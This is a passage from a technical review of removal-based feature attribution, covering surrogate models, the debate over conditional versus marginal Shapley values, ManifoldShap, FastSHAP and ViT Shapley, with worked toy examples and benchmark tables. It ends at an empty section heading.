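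Richman and Wüthrich replace hidden numerical values with the corresponding values of one real driver, m. They do not append the mask or use a number from outside the data. The network therefore receives the same input when everything is hidden as when it is given all of driver m's features, but it should return the average output in the first case and f(m) in the second. To make these two outputs almost equal, they consider only drivers whose prediction is within 0.1% of the average. From these, they choose the one whose rescaled features are closest to zero. Values near zero have little effect on a network's calculations, so this driver is a fairly neutral replacement.

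They also tried a more remote value, setting every hidden feature to 2. In theory this should make no difference to a large network, but in practice the network was harder to train. They attribute this to the network having to learn the average output separately, when it could have found that output within the original model. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets inputs to zero during training, could draw the same masks, but fixing the replacement at zero makes the two extremes hard to calibrate.

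The choice of m resolves the conflict only when all features are hidden. Many drivers are likely to have the same age as driver m, and for them the network receives the same input whether age is visible or hidden. The zero-filled toy surrogate has the same ambiguity, though here it affects only some of the drivers. The procedure would fail for the toy model if we treated x2 as numerical, because f always returns 0 or 1, so no input has an output near the average of 0.5. For categorical features, however, Richman and Wüthrich add an extra category for hidden values, which would remove the problem.

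On drivers held out from training, the calibration worked almost perfectly. The error measure was the Poisson deviance, a loss for counts such as the number of claims. With all features visible, the surrogate scored 23.847, compared with 23.849 for the original model. With all features hidden, it scored 25.446, compared with 25.445 for a constant prediction of the average. On the training data, the surrogate did slightly worse than the original, 23.802 against 23.777. The researchers take this as a sign that the original had overfitted and that masking had corrected some of the overfitting. These comparisons cover only the two subsets whose answers were already known, and the other 510 need a separate check.

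## Why do removal-based explanations want the conditional expectation, and does it explain the model?

A surrogate is worth training only if the conditional expectation is the right number to put into an explanation. Covert and colleagues make the fullest case that it is. They describe each removal-based method by three choices:

- how it removes features, for example by baseline, marginal or conditional removal;
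- which behaviour of the model it tracks, such as the prediction for one input, the loss on that input or the average loss over a dataset;
- how it turns the results into an explanation, for example with Shapley values, the effect of removing each feature on its own, or a small subset that preserves the prediction.

Occlusion, an early method for images, sets one patch at a time to zero, tracks the predicted probability of a class, and scores each patch by how far that probability falls. A developer can change any one of these three choices and keep the other two, for example by replacing the zeros with a surrogate. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of such choices, 68 of them new.

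Several methods use a mask-trained model for the removal step:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frye and colleagues | surrogate | prediction for one input | Shapley values |
| L2X | surrogate | match between the predictions from the subset and from the full input | best subset of a fixed size |
| REAL-X | surrogate | same as L2X | best subset, with a penalty for each feature |
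| INVASE | masked predictor | expected loss against the label | best subset, with a penalty for each feature |

All four approximate conditional removal, though L2X and INVASE do so less reliably, because they train on masks that depend on the input.

A removal method's output for a subset of features should not depend on the hidden values, but in some older methods it does. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves a large object such as a mountain recognisable. In tabular data, LIME replaces a hidden category with a random category other than the true one, so the replacement still depends on the hidden value.

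### The argument from probability

A classifier's output f(x) is usually an estimate of the label's probability given all the features. Covert and colleagues propose to read the output for a subset in the same way, as an estimate q(y | x_S). The estimates for different subsets then constrain one another. If h stands for the hidden values, the laws of probability require

q(y | x_S) = Σ q(y | x_S, h) q(h | x_S),

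where the sum runs over all possible h. The first factor is the model's own output on a complete input. The second is the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Together they leave only one possible value for each subset, and if q is the real distribution of the data, that value is the conditional expectation. The same reasoning works for a regression model that estimates an average outcome.

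Marginal removal breaks the rule if we change the toy model to f(x) = x1 × x2 and treat its output as the probability of a positive label. With no features visible, marginal removal averages f over the data and returns P(1,1) = 0.4. With x1 visible, it returns 0.5 if x1 = 1 and 0 if x1 = 0. Both values of x1 are equally common, so these predictions average 0.25. A forecaster who says 40% now but expects to say 25% on average after seeing x1 is being inconsistent. With x1 visible, conditional removal returns 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4, the same as its prediction with no features visible.

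Some other kinds of removal obey the rule, but for a distribution that differs from the real one. Baseline removal matches a distribution in which every input equals the baseline. Drawing each hidden feature separately from its own column matches a distribution in which all features are independent. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, weights the branches of a tree by how often the data follow them, but the result does not match any distribution.

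The argument applies only if v(S) is interpreted as an observer's belief about the label after seeing x_S. If v(S) is instead a program's output after a change to its input, it is not a forecast and need not average out like one. Consistent predictions can also be wrong, since conditional removal does not fix a poor model.

### Reading the value function as information

If v(S) is a belief about the label, it can measure how much the visible features reveal. Suppose that f is optimal, so f(x) = p(Y | x). Conditional removal then gives p(Y | x_S) for every subset. With cross-entropy as the loss, Covert and colleagues show that the behaviours in their framework become standard quantities from information theory, up to a constant:

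| Behaviour | Quantity under conditional removal |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted probability of class y | p(y \| x_S) |
| Minus the loss on one labelled case | pointwise mutual information: how much less surprising y is once x_S is known |
| Minus the expected loss for one input | minus the divergence KL(p(Y \| x) ‖ p(Y \| x_S)) |
| Minus the average loss over the dataset | mutual information between the label and the visible features |

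For example, let the label in the toy data equal x2, which makes f(x) = x2 optimal. With no features visible, the label has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing x1 = 1 raises the probability that the label is 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The pointwise information is log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits if the label is 1 and log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = −1.32 bits if it is 0. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits, while x2 alone provides the full bit. Shapley values divide that bit into 0.14 for x1 and 0.86 for x2. Under marginal removal, x1 would get nothing, because with x2 hidden the prediction stays at 0.5 whatever x1 is.

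Real models are not optimal, so these interpretations are usually approximate. L2X and REAL-X are exceptions because they compare the prediction from a subset with f's output on all the features. With exact conditional removal, their value function is the negative of the divergence between these two predictions, however good f is.

Covert and colleagues also find some support for conditional removal in psychology. When people imagine how a bad outcome might have turned out differently, they tend to undo its surprising details, a habit Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the downhill rule. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to plausible alternatives. But a common habit of thought is weak evidence for a mathematical definition, and Covert and colleagues say their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive.

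### How the kinds of removal compare on data

Covert and colleagues compared their combinations on three datasets. On census data, a tree-based model predicted from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 4,096 feature subsets as a reference, then explained 256 predictions with every method. The surrogate's explanations were on average closest to the reference by both correlation and squared error, but they had occasional large errors. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive, perhaps because the features in this dataset are only weakly dependent. Because the separate models also estimate conditional expectations, the experiment shows that a surrogate is a good substitute for them, but not whether the conditional expectation makes a better explanation.

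The second dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the explanations covered a network's loss on single images. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but replacing pixels with zeros cannot show that the gap matters, because its pixels are already zero. Shapley values computed with the surrogate did highlight the gap, but the surrogate worked badly when Covert and colleagues removed one pixel at a time from the complete image. The neighbouring pixels contained almost all the information in the missing one, so the loss barely changed and the scores were mostly noise.

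To score the explanations, the researchers deleted pixels from 100 digits in order of importance and recorded how much the loss rose. A higher score means that the explanation found pixels the network needed. The scoring procedure itself has to remove pixels somehow, and they tried three ways. These are the scores for explanations that used Shapley values:

| Removal used for scoring | Baseline explanations | Marginal explanations | Surrogate explanations |
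| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 10.3 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Surrogate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Separate masked predictor | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Explanations did best when the scoring removed features the same way they did. The last row seems to be a fairer test because no explanation used the masked predictor. But that predictor also approximates conditional removal, and the test measures how informative the chosen pixels are about the digit, which may differ from how the original network used them.

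The breast cancer data covered 510 patients, and a logistic regression predicted the molecular subtype of each tumour from 100 genes. Each method ranked the genes, and Covert and colleagues trained new models on the top 1, 2, and so on up to 20 genes. The ranking from the surrogate with Shapley values gave the lowest average loss. This is good evidence that conditional removal helps find informative genes. However, like the last row of the table, the test credits a method for finding information in the data whether or not the original model relied on it.

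### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The toy model f(x) = x2 never uses x1, but conditional removal gives x1 some credit. For the input (1,1), the value functions are:

| Visible features | Conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each comes first in half of the orders. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

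φ1 = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15,

φ2 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35.

Under marginal removal, φ1 is 0 and φ2 is 0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output. Under conditional removal, the credit for x1 depends entirely on the data. If the two features agree with probability a, then φ1 = (a − 0.5) / 2. This is 0 when the features are independent and 0.25 when they always agree, in which case x1 and x2 get equal credit. For the input (0,1), where the features disagree, x1 gets −0.15 and x2 gets 0.65.

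*The many Shapley values for model explanation* treats such credit as a violation of the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model ignores receive zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, normally including Dummy. Those axioms still hold here because they apply to the value function v, not to the model, and v changes when x1 becomes visible. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't determine which value function to use.

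A second example from the same paper shows how odd the results can look. Let f(x, y) = 100x + y, and let the data consist of (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) in equal numbers. Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional Shapley value of y is about +16 for the input (1,0) and about −8 for (1,1). In these data y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so observing y = 0 raises the expected output. The score for y mostly reflects what y implies about x, because the direct effect of y is only 1.

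The paper also tests a linear model of diabetes progression that uses three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, partly because they were estimated by exact matching. When every value in a row is unique, the first feature in each ordering receives all the credit, so every feature gets the same score. A smooth surrogate would avoid that problem, but it would still credit unused features that correlate with used ones, as the toy example shows with exact probabilities.

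### The causal case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the dispute to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. If x1 and x2 tend to agree, observing that x1 is 1 makes it more likely that x2 is 1, but setting the model's first input to 1 doesn't change the second. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the model's inputs. The real features may influence one another in unknown ways, but anyone can change one input without changing the others.

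Judea Pearl's theory of causality has a notation for this, in which do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the inputs in S to the values x_S. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, H)],

where H stands for hidden values drawn without regard to x_S. This is marginal removal. No knowledge of causes in the outside world is necessary, because the formula concerns only the program. The original SHAP paper defined its value function as the conditional expectation and then used marginal removal as an approximation that was easier to compute. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was right all along and the definition was wrong.

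They support this with experiments on linear models, f(x) = α0 + Σ αj xj, taking αj(xj − E[Xj]) as the correct score for feature j. On simulated data and on movement data from smartphones, marginal Shapley values came closer to these scores than conditional ones. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that for a linear model this formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore compared marginal removal with its own definition, so they show how much the two kinds of removal can differ but cannot show which is right.

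Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose of the explanation. In one of their cases, an applicant who has been refused a bank loan wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because some of the features changed under the conditional ranking had little or no effect on the output. The test favors marginal removal by design, since it changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. But that is close to what the applicant needs to know, provided that the features can change separately in real life.

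Their other case is a search for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Marginal removal gives the dropped genes no credit, even if the lasso kept the wrong one. Conditional removal spreads the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

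With an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal removal found about as many true genes as conditional removal had found with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. Conditional removal therefore had an advantage in this case partly because it made up for a poor choice of model.

### When marginal removal hides a dependence

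Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour. If x1 and x2 always agreed, the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2) / 2 would return the same output for every real case. At (1,1), marginal removal would give x1 a score of 0.5, 0 or 0.25 respectively. Conditional removal would give both features 0.25 for all three models.

A developer can use this freedom to hide a feature's importance. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of 49,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched only the person's recorded sex. The altered model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The importance of sex fell to zero under marginal removal, but the two networks' explanations were similar under conditional removal,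 which they carried out with a generative model.

The marginal score of zero is correct, but it measures only the response that the penalty trained the network to eliminate. The altered network can still treat men and women differently, because other features carry much of the same information. An auditor who looked only at the marginal score would miss this.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns of the opposite mistake. If a rule forbids the use of a feature and the model doesn't use it, conditional removal may still credit that feature, making it look as if the rule was broken. In the toy example, the 0.15 for x1 is a useful warning if the concern is how outcomes differ between groups, but it is misleading to someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. It also cannot show whether x2 is only a proxy for x1 or a legitimate predictor that happens to correlate with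 it.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the same effect in health data. They left body mass index out of a linear model of five-year mortality, but conditional removal still gave it credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They suggest using this effect to detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded, though they add that a simple check of correlations could detect this too.

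The results of the outlier test, in which up to two thirds of the marginal explanations were wrong, are harder to dismiss as a difference of purpose. In one case, marginal removal ranked an ordinary feature, x7, above three of the five that made the point an outlier. Such scores do not explain the alarm that the user saw, though a defender of marginal removal can still say that they describe how the detector responds to changed inputs. Frye and colleagues knew the true distributions and sampled from them to compute the conditional values, so the test does not measure the accuracy of surrogates.

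Marginal scores can also mislead about a whole dataset. In another simulation, two features represented disease severity and treatment intensity, and the label represented death. Sicker patients got more treatment, so treatment was correlated with death, even though it slightly lowered the risk among equally sick patients. Averaged over the data, the Shapley values should show how much each feature adds to the model's accuracy. The conditional value for treatment was positive, but the marginal value was negative, as if the feature made the predictions worse, because marginal removal gave too much weight to rare combinations such as intensive treatment of mild disease. Frye and colleagues also found negative marginal values in a network that estimated the age of shellfish from closely correlated weights and lengths.

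### The surrogate as a different model

A surrogate is a separate network, so even someone who accepts conditional removal may object that explaining the surrogate does not explain f. A trained surrogate matches f only approximately, even when every feature is visible. A developer can use f(x) for the full subset and the average output for the empty one, but the values for all other subsets still depend on the surrogate.

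Errors in the surrogate's outputs for feature subsets are hard to notice. Suppose the toy surrogate returned 0.7 instead of the correct 0.8 when only x1 = 1 is visible. The Shapley value of x1 would fall by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, and that of x2 would rise to 0.40. The values would still add up to 0.5, so the usual check that they sum to the difference between the prediction and the average would not reveal the mistake.

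Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, add that a surrogate is harder to train than the model it stands in for. It has to make predictions for every subset of features, while f handles only complete inputs. If f needed a large network and a lot of data, a surrogate that falls short of f on complete inputs may well do worse on partial ones. A developer can test this practical objection by measuring the surrogate's loss on new data.

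Even a perfect surrogate would give the same explanation for two models that agree on all real inputs but use different features. Someone who thinks an explanation should reveal this difference is objecting to conditional removal itself.

A masked predictor is even further from f, because it learns from the labels. In the earlier case, the label always equals x1 and the model is still f(x) = x2. For the input (1,1), the masked predictor returns 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with x1 visible, 0.8 with x2 visible and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then 0.35 for x1 and 0.15 for x2, the reverse of what the surrogate gives. They describe the data correctly, but they assign most of the prediction to a feature that f never uses. Their sum is correct here too, because f and the masked predictor agree on this input.

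### ManifoldShap

Two of the researchers behind the causal argument later looked for a middle way. Taufiq and colleagues agree that an explanation should set inputs rather than observe them, but they accept that a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs are a poor basis for explaining it. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws hidden values as marginal removal does and then keeps only the completed inputs that fall within a region Z of realistic ones:

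v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

In practice, a classifier identifies which completed inputs are realistic, and the method averages f over those. Realistic inputs can be defined as those whose probability density is above some threshold, or as those in the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data. The method needs one extra classifier but no surrogate.

Averaging only over Z also limits what a dishonest developer can achieve. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ. Conditional removal does not guarantee this when Z leaves out some of the data, because its average includes the rare cases outside Z, where the models can differ by any amount.

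The result depends on where the region's boundary lies. In the toy example, a region that includes all four combinations gives the ordinary marginal values, 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. If the threshold instead excludes (0,1) and (1,0), which each make up a tenth of the data, then the only completion in the region when x1 = 1 is visible is (1,1), so v({1}) is 1 and each feature gets 0.25. The model ignores x1, yet x1 now gets more credit than the 0.15 it gets under conditional removal. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region protects better against manipulation but makes the scores depend more on the data and less on what the model does with each input.

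They tested the method on a simulated model that returned x1 and ignored x2, where the two features had a correlation of 0.85. Conditional removal ranked x2 above x1 for more than 30% of 500 inputs. They used the exact conditional distributions, so estimation error was not the cause. In this simulation, conditional removal assigns 0.425 × x2 to x2 and the rest of the prediction to x1, so x2 ranks higher whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.85 × x2, which happens for 32% of inputs. ManifoldShap ranked x2 first for 4% of inputs, and purely interventional values, which include marginal values as a special case, never did.

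Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, x2 ranked first for more than half of the inputs under the purely interventional values and for about 10% under ManifoldShap.

They also repeated an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. On realistic inputs, the attacked model classified criminal defendants using only their race, or communities' crime rates using only their racial make-up. On unrealistic inputs, it switched to two invented columns that correlated with race. Both marginal removal and conditional removal with a surrogate ranked an invented column as the most important feature more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first.

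These results probably overstate how well the method works. Taufiq and colleagues used the same region for the explanations as the one that determined where the attacked model changed its behaviour, and a real auditor would not know that boundary. They also judged every method by its distance from the unaltered model's interventional values, which counts any credit for a correlated but unused feature as an error.

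### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one definition. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values: Conditional vs. Marginal* (2024) returned to the choice five years after the original causal argument. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen described conditional Shapley values as the standard for explanations of this kind and left marginal ones out of their study. But the widely used SHAP software adopted marginal removal as its default. That default still draws objections, and in 2026 Borgonovo and colleagues warned about impossible inputs such as retired children.

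Some researchers want scores that reflect causes in the outside world, which neither kind of removal provides. In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed a version of the Shapley value that follows the causal links among the real features, but using it requires knowing those links. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context", and cites work on suppressor variables, which are unrelated to an outcome but still help to predict it.

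For example, suppose a skin thermometer's reading is the patient's temperature plus an error caused by the room's warmth, and a second sensor measures this error. A good model subtracts the measured error from the thermometer reading. Marginal removal assigns credit to the second sensor because changing its value changes the output, while conditional removal does so because the sensor makes the thermometer reading more informative. Both scores correctly describe the prediction, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that warm rooms affect the patient's temperature.

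## How do fast Shapley value estimators use these models?

Suppose a method estimates the Shapley values for one prediction from 2,000 sampled subsets. With marginal removal, averaging over 100 rows of the dataset for each subset would take 200,000 runs of the model. A surrogate would be run only 2,000 times, once per subset.

For a large network even 2,000 runs are slow, and explaining the next prediction takes another 2,000. Jethani and colleagues designed FastSHAP to avoid these runs as well. It trains a second network, an amortized explainer, which takes a complete input and outputs a Shapley value for every feature in one pass. The explainer learns from values of v(S) computed with the surrogate.

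### Shapley values as a regression problem

A network usually learns from examples with correct answers, but here each correct answer would itself take thousands of runs. FastSHAP gets around this with a theorem that Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. According to the theorem, the Shapley values are the numbers φ_1 to φ_d that minimise

E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ_i)²],

where ∅ is the empty subset, the sum runs over the features in S, and the average runs over subsets drawn from the Shapley kernel. The numbers also have to satisfy the constraint

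φ_1 + … + φ_d = v(D) − v(∅).

For each subset, the scores of the visible features should add up as closely as possible to the change in the prediction when those features appear. For the full set, the sum must match the change exactly.

In the toy example at x = (1,1), a perfect surrogate returns 0.5 with nothing visible, 0.8 with x1 visible, and 1 with x2 or both visible. The kernel gives {1} and {2} equal weight, so the task is to minimise

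(0.3 − φ1)² + (0.5 − φ2)², with φ1 + φ2 = 0.5.

Without the constraint, the answer would be 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8. This is 0.3 too much. Subtracting half of the excess from each score gives 0.15 and 0.35, the same values as the Shapley formula. This two-step solution works for any number of features because the kernel treats them all alike.

KernelSHAP, the sampling method from the original SHAP paper, solves the regression with a random sample of subsets. It has to start again for every input.

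### Training the explainer

FastSHAP solves the regression for all inputs at once, by letting a network produce the scores:

1. Train a surrogate on random masks.
2. Draw an input x, a class y, and a subset S from the Shapley kernel.
3. Run the explainer on the complete input to get one score per feature.
4. Add the same amount to every score, so that they sum to v(D) − v(∅).
5. Run the surrogate on x_S and compare v(S) − v(∅) with the sum of the scores for the features in S. The squared difference is the loss.
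6. Adjust the explainer's weights to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

Training the explainer does not require any correct Shapley values. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the explainer that minimises the average loss also minimises the loss for each input, so by the theorem it returns the exact Shapley values of v.

The correction in step 4 enforces the constraint and can never increase the total squared error. Suppose the toy explainer outputs 0.25 and 0.35, where the correct values are 0.15 and 0.35. The scores add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the correction takes 0.05 off each and leaves 0.20 and 0.30. This makes the second score wrong, but reduces the total squared error from 0.01 to 0.005. The correction moves the scores to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The correct values also satisfy it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the move brings the scores closer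 to the correct values, unless the scores already had the right sum.

On census data, the average distance from the reference values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only to the finished explainer, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. Adding a penalty for a wrong sum was less effective.

Comparing the explainer with a single subset per input gives a noisy signal. For tabular data, drawing 32 to 64 subsets per input and pairing each subset with its complement both made the explainer more accurate.

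### How many evaluations FastSHAP saves

The first tests used four tabular datasets: census records with 12 features, a bank's marketing campaign with 17, online news articles with 60 and company bankruptcies with 96. Jethani and colleagues computed reference values by running KernelSHAP until it converged, with the same surrogate supplying v(S). They then counted how many evaluations of v other methods needed to match the accuracy of one pass of the explainer. The table gives the range of these counts across the census, news and bankruptcy data.

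| Method | Evaluations needed |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Averaging over random orders of the features | 300–1,000 |
| The same, with orders chosen to offset each other's errors | 200–500 |

On the marketing data, they repeated the comparison with three versions of v, based on a surrogate, marginal removal and baseline removal. In each case the other methods needed at least 200 evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000. The explainer therefore reduces the number of evaluations per explanation whether or not v uses a surrogate. The surrogate makes training practical, since every training step needs new values of v(S), and it keeps those values tied to realistic inputs.

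### FastSHAP on images

For photographs, the explainer scored 196 regions in a 14 × 14 grid. Computing reference Shapley values would have taken too long, so Jethani and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring regions mattered to the classification. They trained an evaluator on random masks to reproduce the original model's output, then measured how often the evaluator's top class still matched the original prediction. They removed the most important regions first in the exclusion test, where lower scores are better, and showed them first in the inclusion test, where higher scores are better. Each score is averaged over all amounts of removal for 1,000 images.

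| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are photo datasets with ten classes each, and GradCAM is a common method based on the network's gradients. FastSHAP did best on exclusion, though GradCAM came close on Imagenette. KernelSHAP with the surrogate did best on inclusion.

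The gap between the first two rows shows that at least one method was fairly inaccurate, because both estimate the Shapley values of the same kind of surrogate and exact calculations would give nearly identical scores. FastSHAP ran without the sum correction on images, but this cannot explain the gap, because leaving out the correction ideally shifts the scores of all regions in an image by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same. For example, the toy scores become 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.15 and 0.35.

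FastSHAP took about two seconds to explain 1,000 Imagenette images, while KernelSHAP with the surrogate took almost ten hours. Training FastSHAP took nearly two and a half hours, as long as KernelSHAP needed for about 250 images. On CIFAR-10, training took as long as about 1,500 KernelSHAP explanations. An amortized explainer like FastSHAP therefore saves no time when only a handful of predictions need explaining.

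### ViT Shapley

A year later, Covert and colleagues adapted the method to vision transformers. Their version, ViT Shapley, uses the fine-tuned surrogate with masked attention described earlier.

They first checked whether the fine-tuning was necessary. They removed random patches in seven ways and measured the divergence between the prediction on what remained and the prediction on the whole image. Five of the ways used the classifier as it was:

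- masking the attention before the softmax;
- masking it after the softmax;
- setting the pixels to zero;
- setting the patches' internal representations to zero;
- pasting in random patches from other images.

The other two used a fine-tuned copy, with masked attention or zeroed pixels. Most of the methods did well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the unmodified classifier's predictions drifted away. Both fine-tuned versions stayed closest throughout.

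This is a fair way to rank the methods because the average divergence, like the surrogate's training loss, is lowest for the method closest to the conditional expectation. It does not measure how close that method is.

The explainer is also a vision transformer. It starts as a copy of the surrogate, plus one more attention layer and three ordinary layers that output a Shapley value for each patch and class. Starting from a trained network gave a lower loss than starting from scratch. Training took about 19 hours for ImageNette (the same collection of photographs) and 60 hours for MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal.

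### What the training loss guarantees

FastSHAP's theory describes a perfect explainer. Covert and colleagues added a theorem about imperfect ones. If an explainer's scores always have the right sum, its average distance from the exact Shapley values is at most

√(2 H_{d−1} (L − L*)).

L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H_{d−1} is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). The distance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all features.

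The proof relies on the loss for a single input being a quadratic function of the scores. Among the permitted scores, the loss is lowest at the Shapley values. Its curvature is at least 1/H_{d−1} for every input, so scores with a loss close to this minimum must be close to the Shapley values.

The toy example has d = 2, so H_1 = 1. The exact values, 0.15 and 0.35, have a loss of

½(0.3 − 0.15)² + ½(0.5 − 0.35)² = 0.0225.

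This is L* for the input (1,1). It is above zero because no two scores can match v for both single features and also have the right sum. The corrected scores, 0.20 and 0.30, have a loss of 0.025, which is 0.0025 above L*. The bound is therefore √(2 × 0.0025), or about 0.07, and it exactly equals the distance between the two pairs of scores.

The match occurs because, among scores with the right sum, the loss has the same curvature in every direction. For a single input, the squared distance therefore always equals 2H_{d−1} times the excess loss, and the bound can be loose only because it averages over inputs. Covert and colleagues advise against using the bound to measure accuracy because they regard it as loose and because L* is unknown. The unknown L* is the more serious problem. They recommend using the loss to choose between explainers, which works because L* is the same for all explainers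 of one surrogate.

An explainer with a nearly optimal loss could also have errors larger than the values it is meant to estimate. For 196 patches, 2H_{d−1} is about 11.7, so an excess loss of 0.001 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.11. Suppose the patches together raise a class's probability by 0.9, and each contributes equally. Every Shapley value is then about 0.0046, and the distance of the whole explanation from zero is 0.064, which is smaller than the typical distance of 0.11.

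### Accuracy relative to the surrogate

Both the theorem and the reference values assume that the surrogate's v is correct. In the earlier toy example, where the surrogate returned 0.7 instead of 0.8, a perfect explainer would reproduce the wrong Shapley values, 0.10 and 0.40, with zero excess loss. KernelSHAP would converge to the same values, so comparing the explainer's output with KernelSHAP's would show no error.

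The surrogate approximates the conditional expectation, and the explainer then approximates the surrogate's Shapley values. Claims that an explainer is accurate therefore concern only the second approximation, and improving the explainer cannot correct errors in the first. For the same reason, FastSHAP's match with its reference values on four tables is not evidence that those values were right for the original model.

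### How ViT Shapley performed

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with methods based on attention, gradients and removal. Insertion is the average probability of the class as patches are added in order of importance, and deletion is the average as they are removed in that order. Faithfulness is the correlation between the summed scores of the removed patches and the resulting drop in the prediction. These are some of the results for the true class, averaged over 1,000 images from each dataset.

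| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | ImageNette, faithfulness | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion | MURA, faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.308 |
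| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

RISE averages the model's output over many random masks that leave a patch visible, LRP traces the prediction back through the layers, and leave-one-out removes one patch at a time. The methods differ most clearly in their deletion scores, especially for the X-rays. Their insertion scores hardly differ on ImageNette, where even a random order scores 0.951 because the objects are large and a few patches are usually enough to recognise them.

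ViT Shapley led even more clearly in explaining classes other than the true one. On ImageNette its insertion score for these was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. Many of the other methods produced similar maps for every class.

The comparison favours ViT Shapley to some extent, because the surrogate used to train its explainer was also used to score the results, while RISE and leave-one-out hid patches with zeros. But ViT Shapley still did best when the scoring used a separate evaluator trained on the true labels. It did worse than several methods in a test that deleted the most important patches and retrained the classifier on the rest. The researchers suspect that the shape and position of the deleted area revealed the class. When they retrained without position information, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest drop in accuracy, at least for small numbers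 of deleted patches.

To measure the explainer's own error, they ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 ImageNette images, again with the surrogate's v. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations, or 40,000 with paired subsets, to become as accurate as one pass of ViT Shapley. One pass takes about 10 milliseconds, whereas convergence took 30 minutes to two hours per image.

The explainer's values had a correlation with the converged values of nearly 0.8 for the true class, which leaves more than a third of the variation between patches unexplained, and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. The converged values also did better on the benchmarks, with a deletion score of 0.589 against the explainer's 0.691. ViT Shapley therefore beat the other fast methods even though its estimates were still fairly rough. KernelSHAP estimates from a few thousand samples, as in the FastSHAP image tests, would have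 been rougher still.

### Learning from noisy estimates

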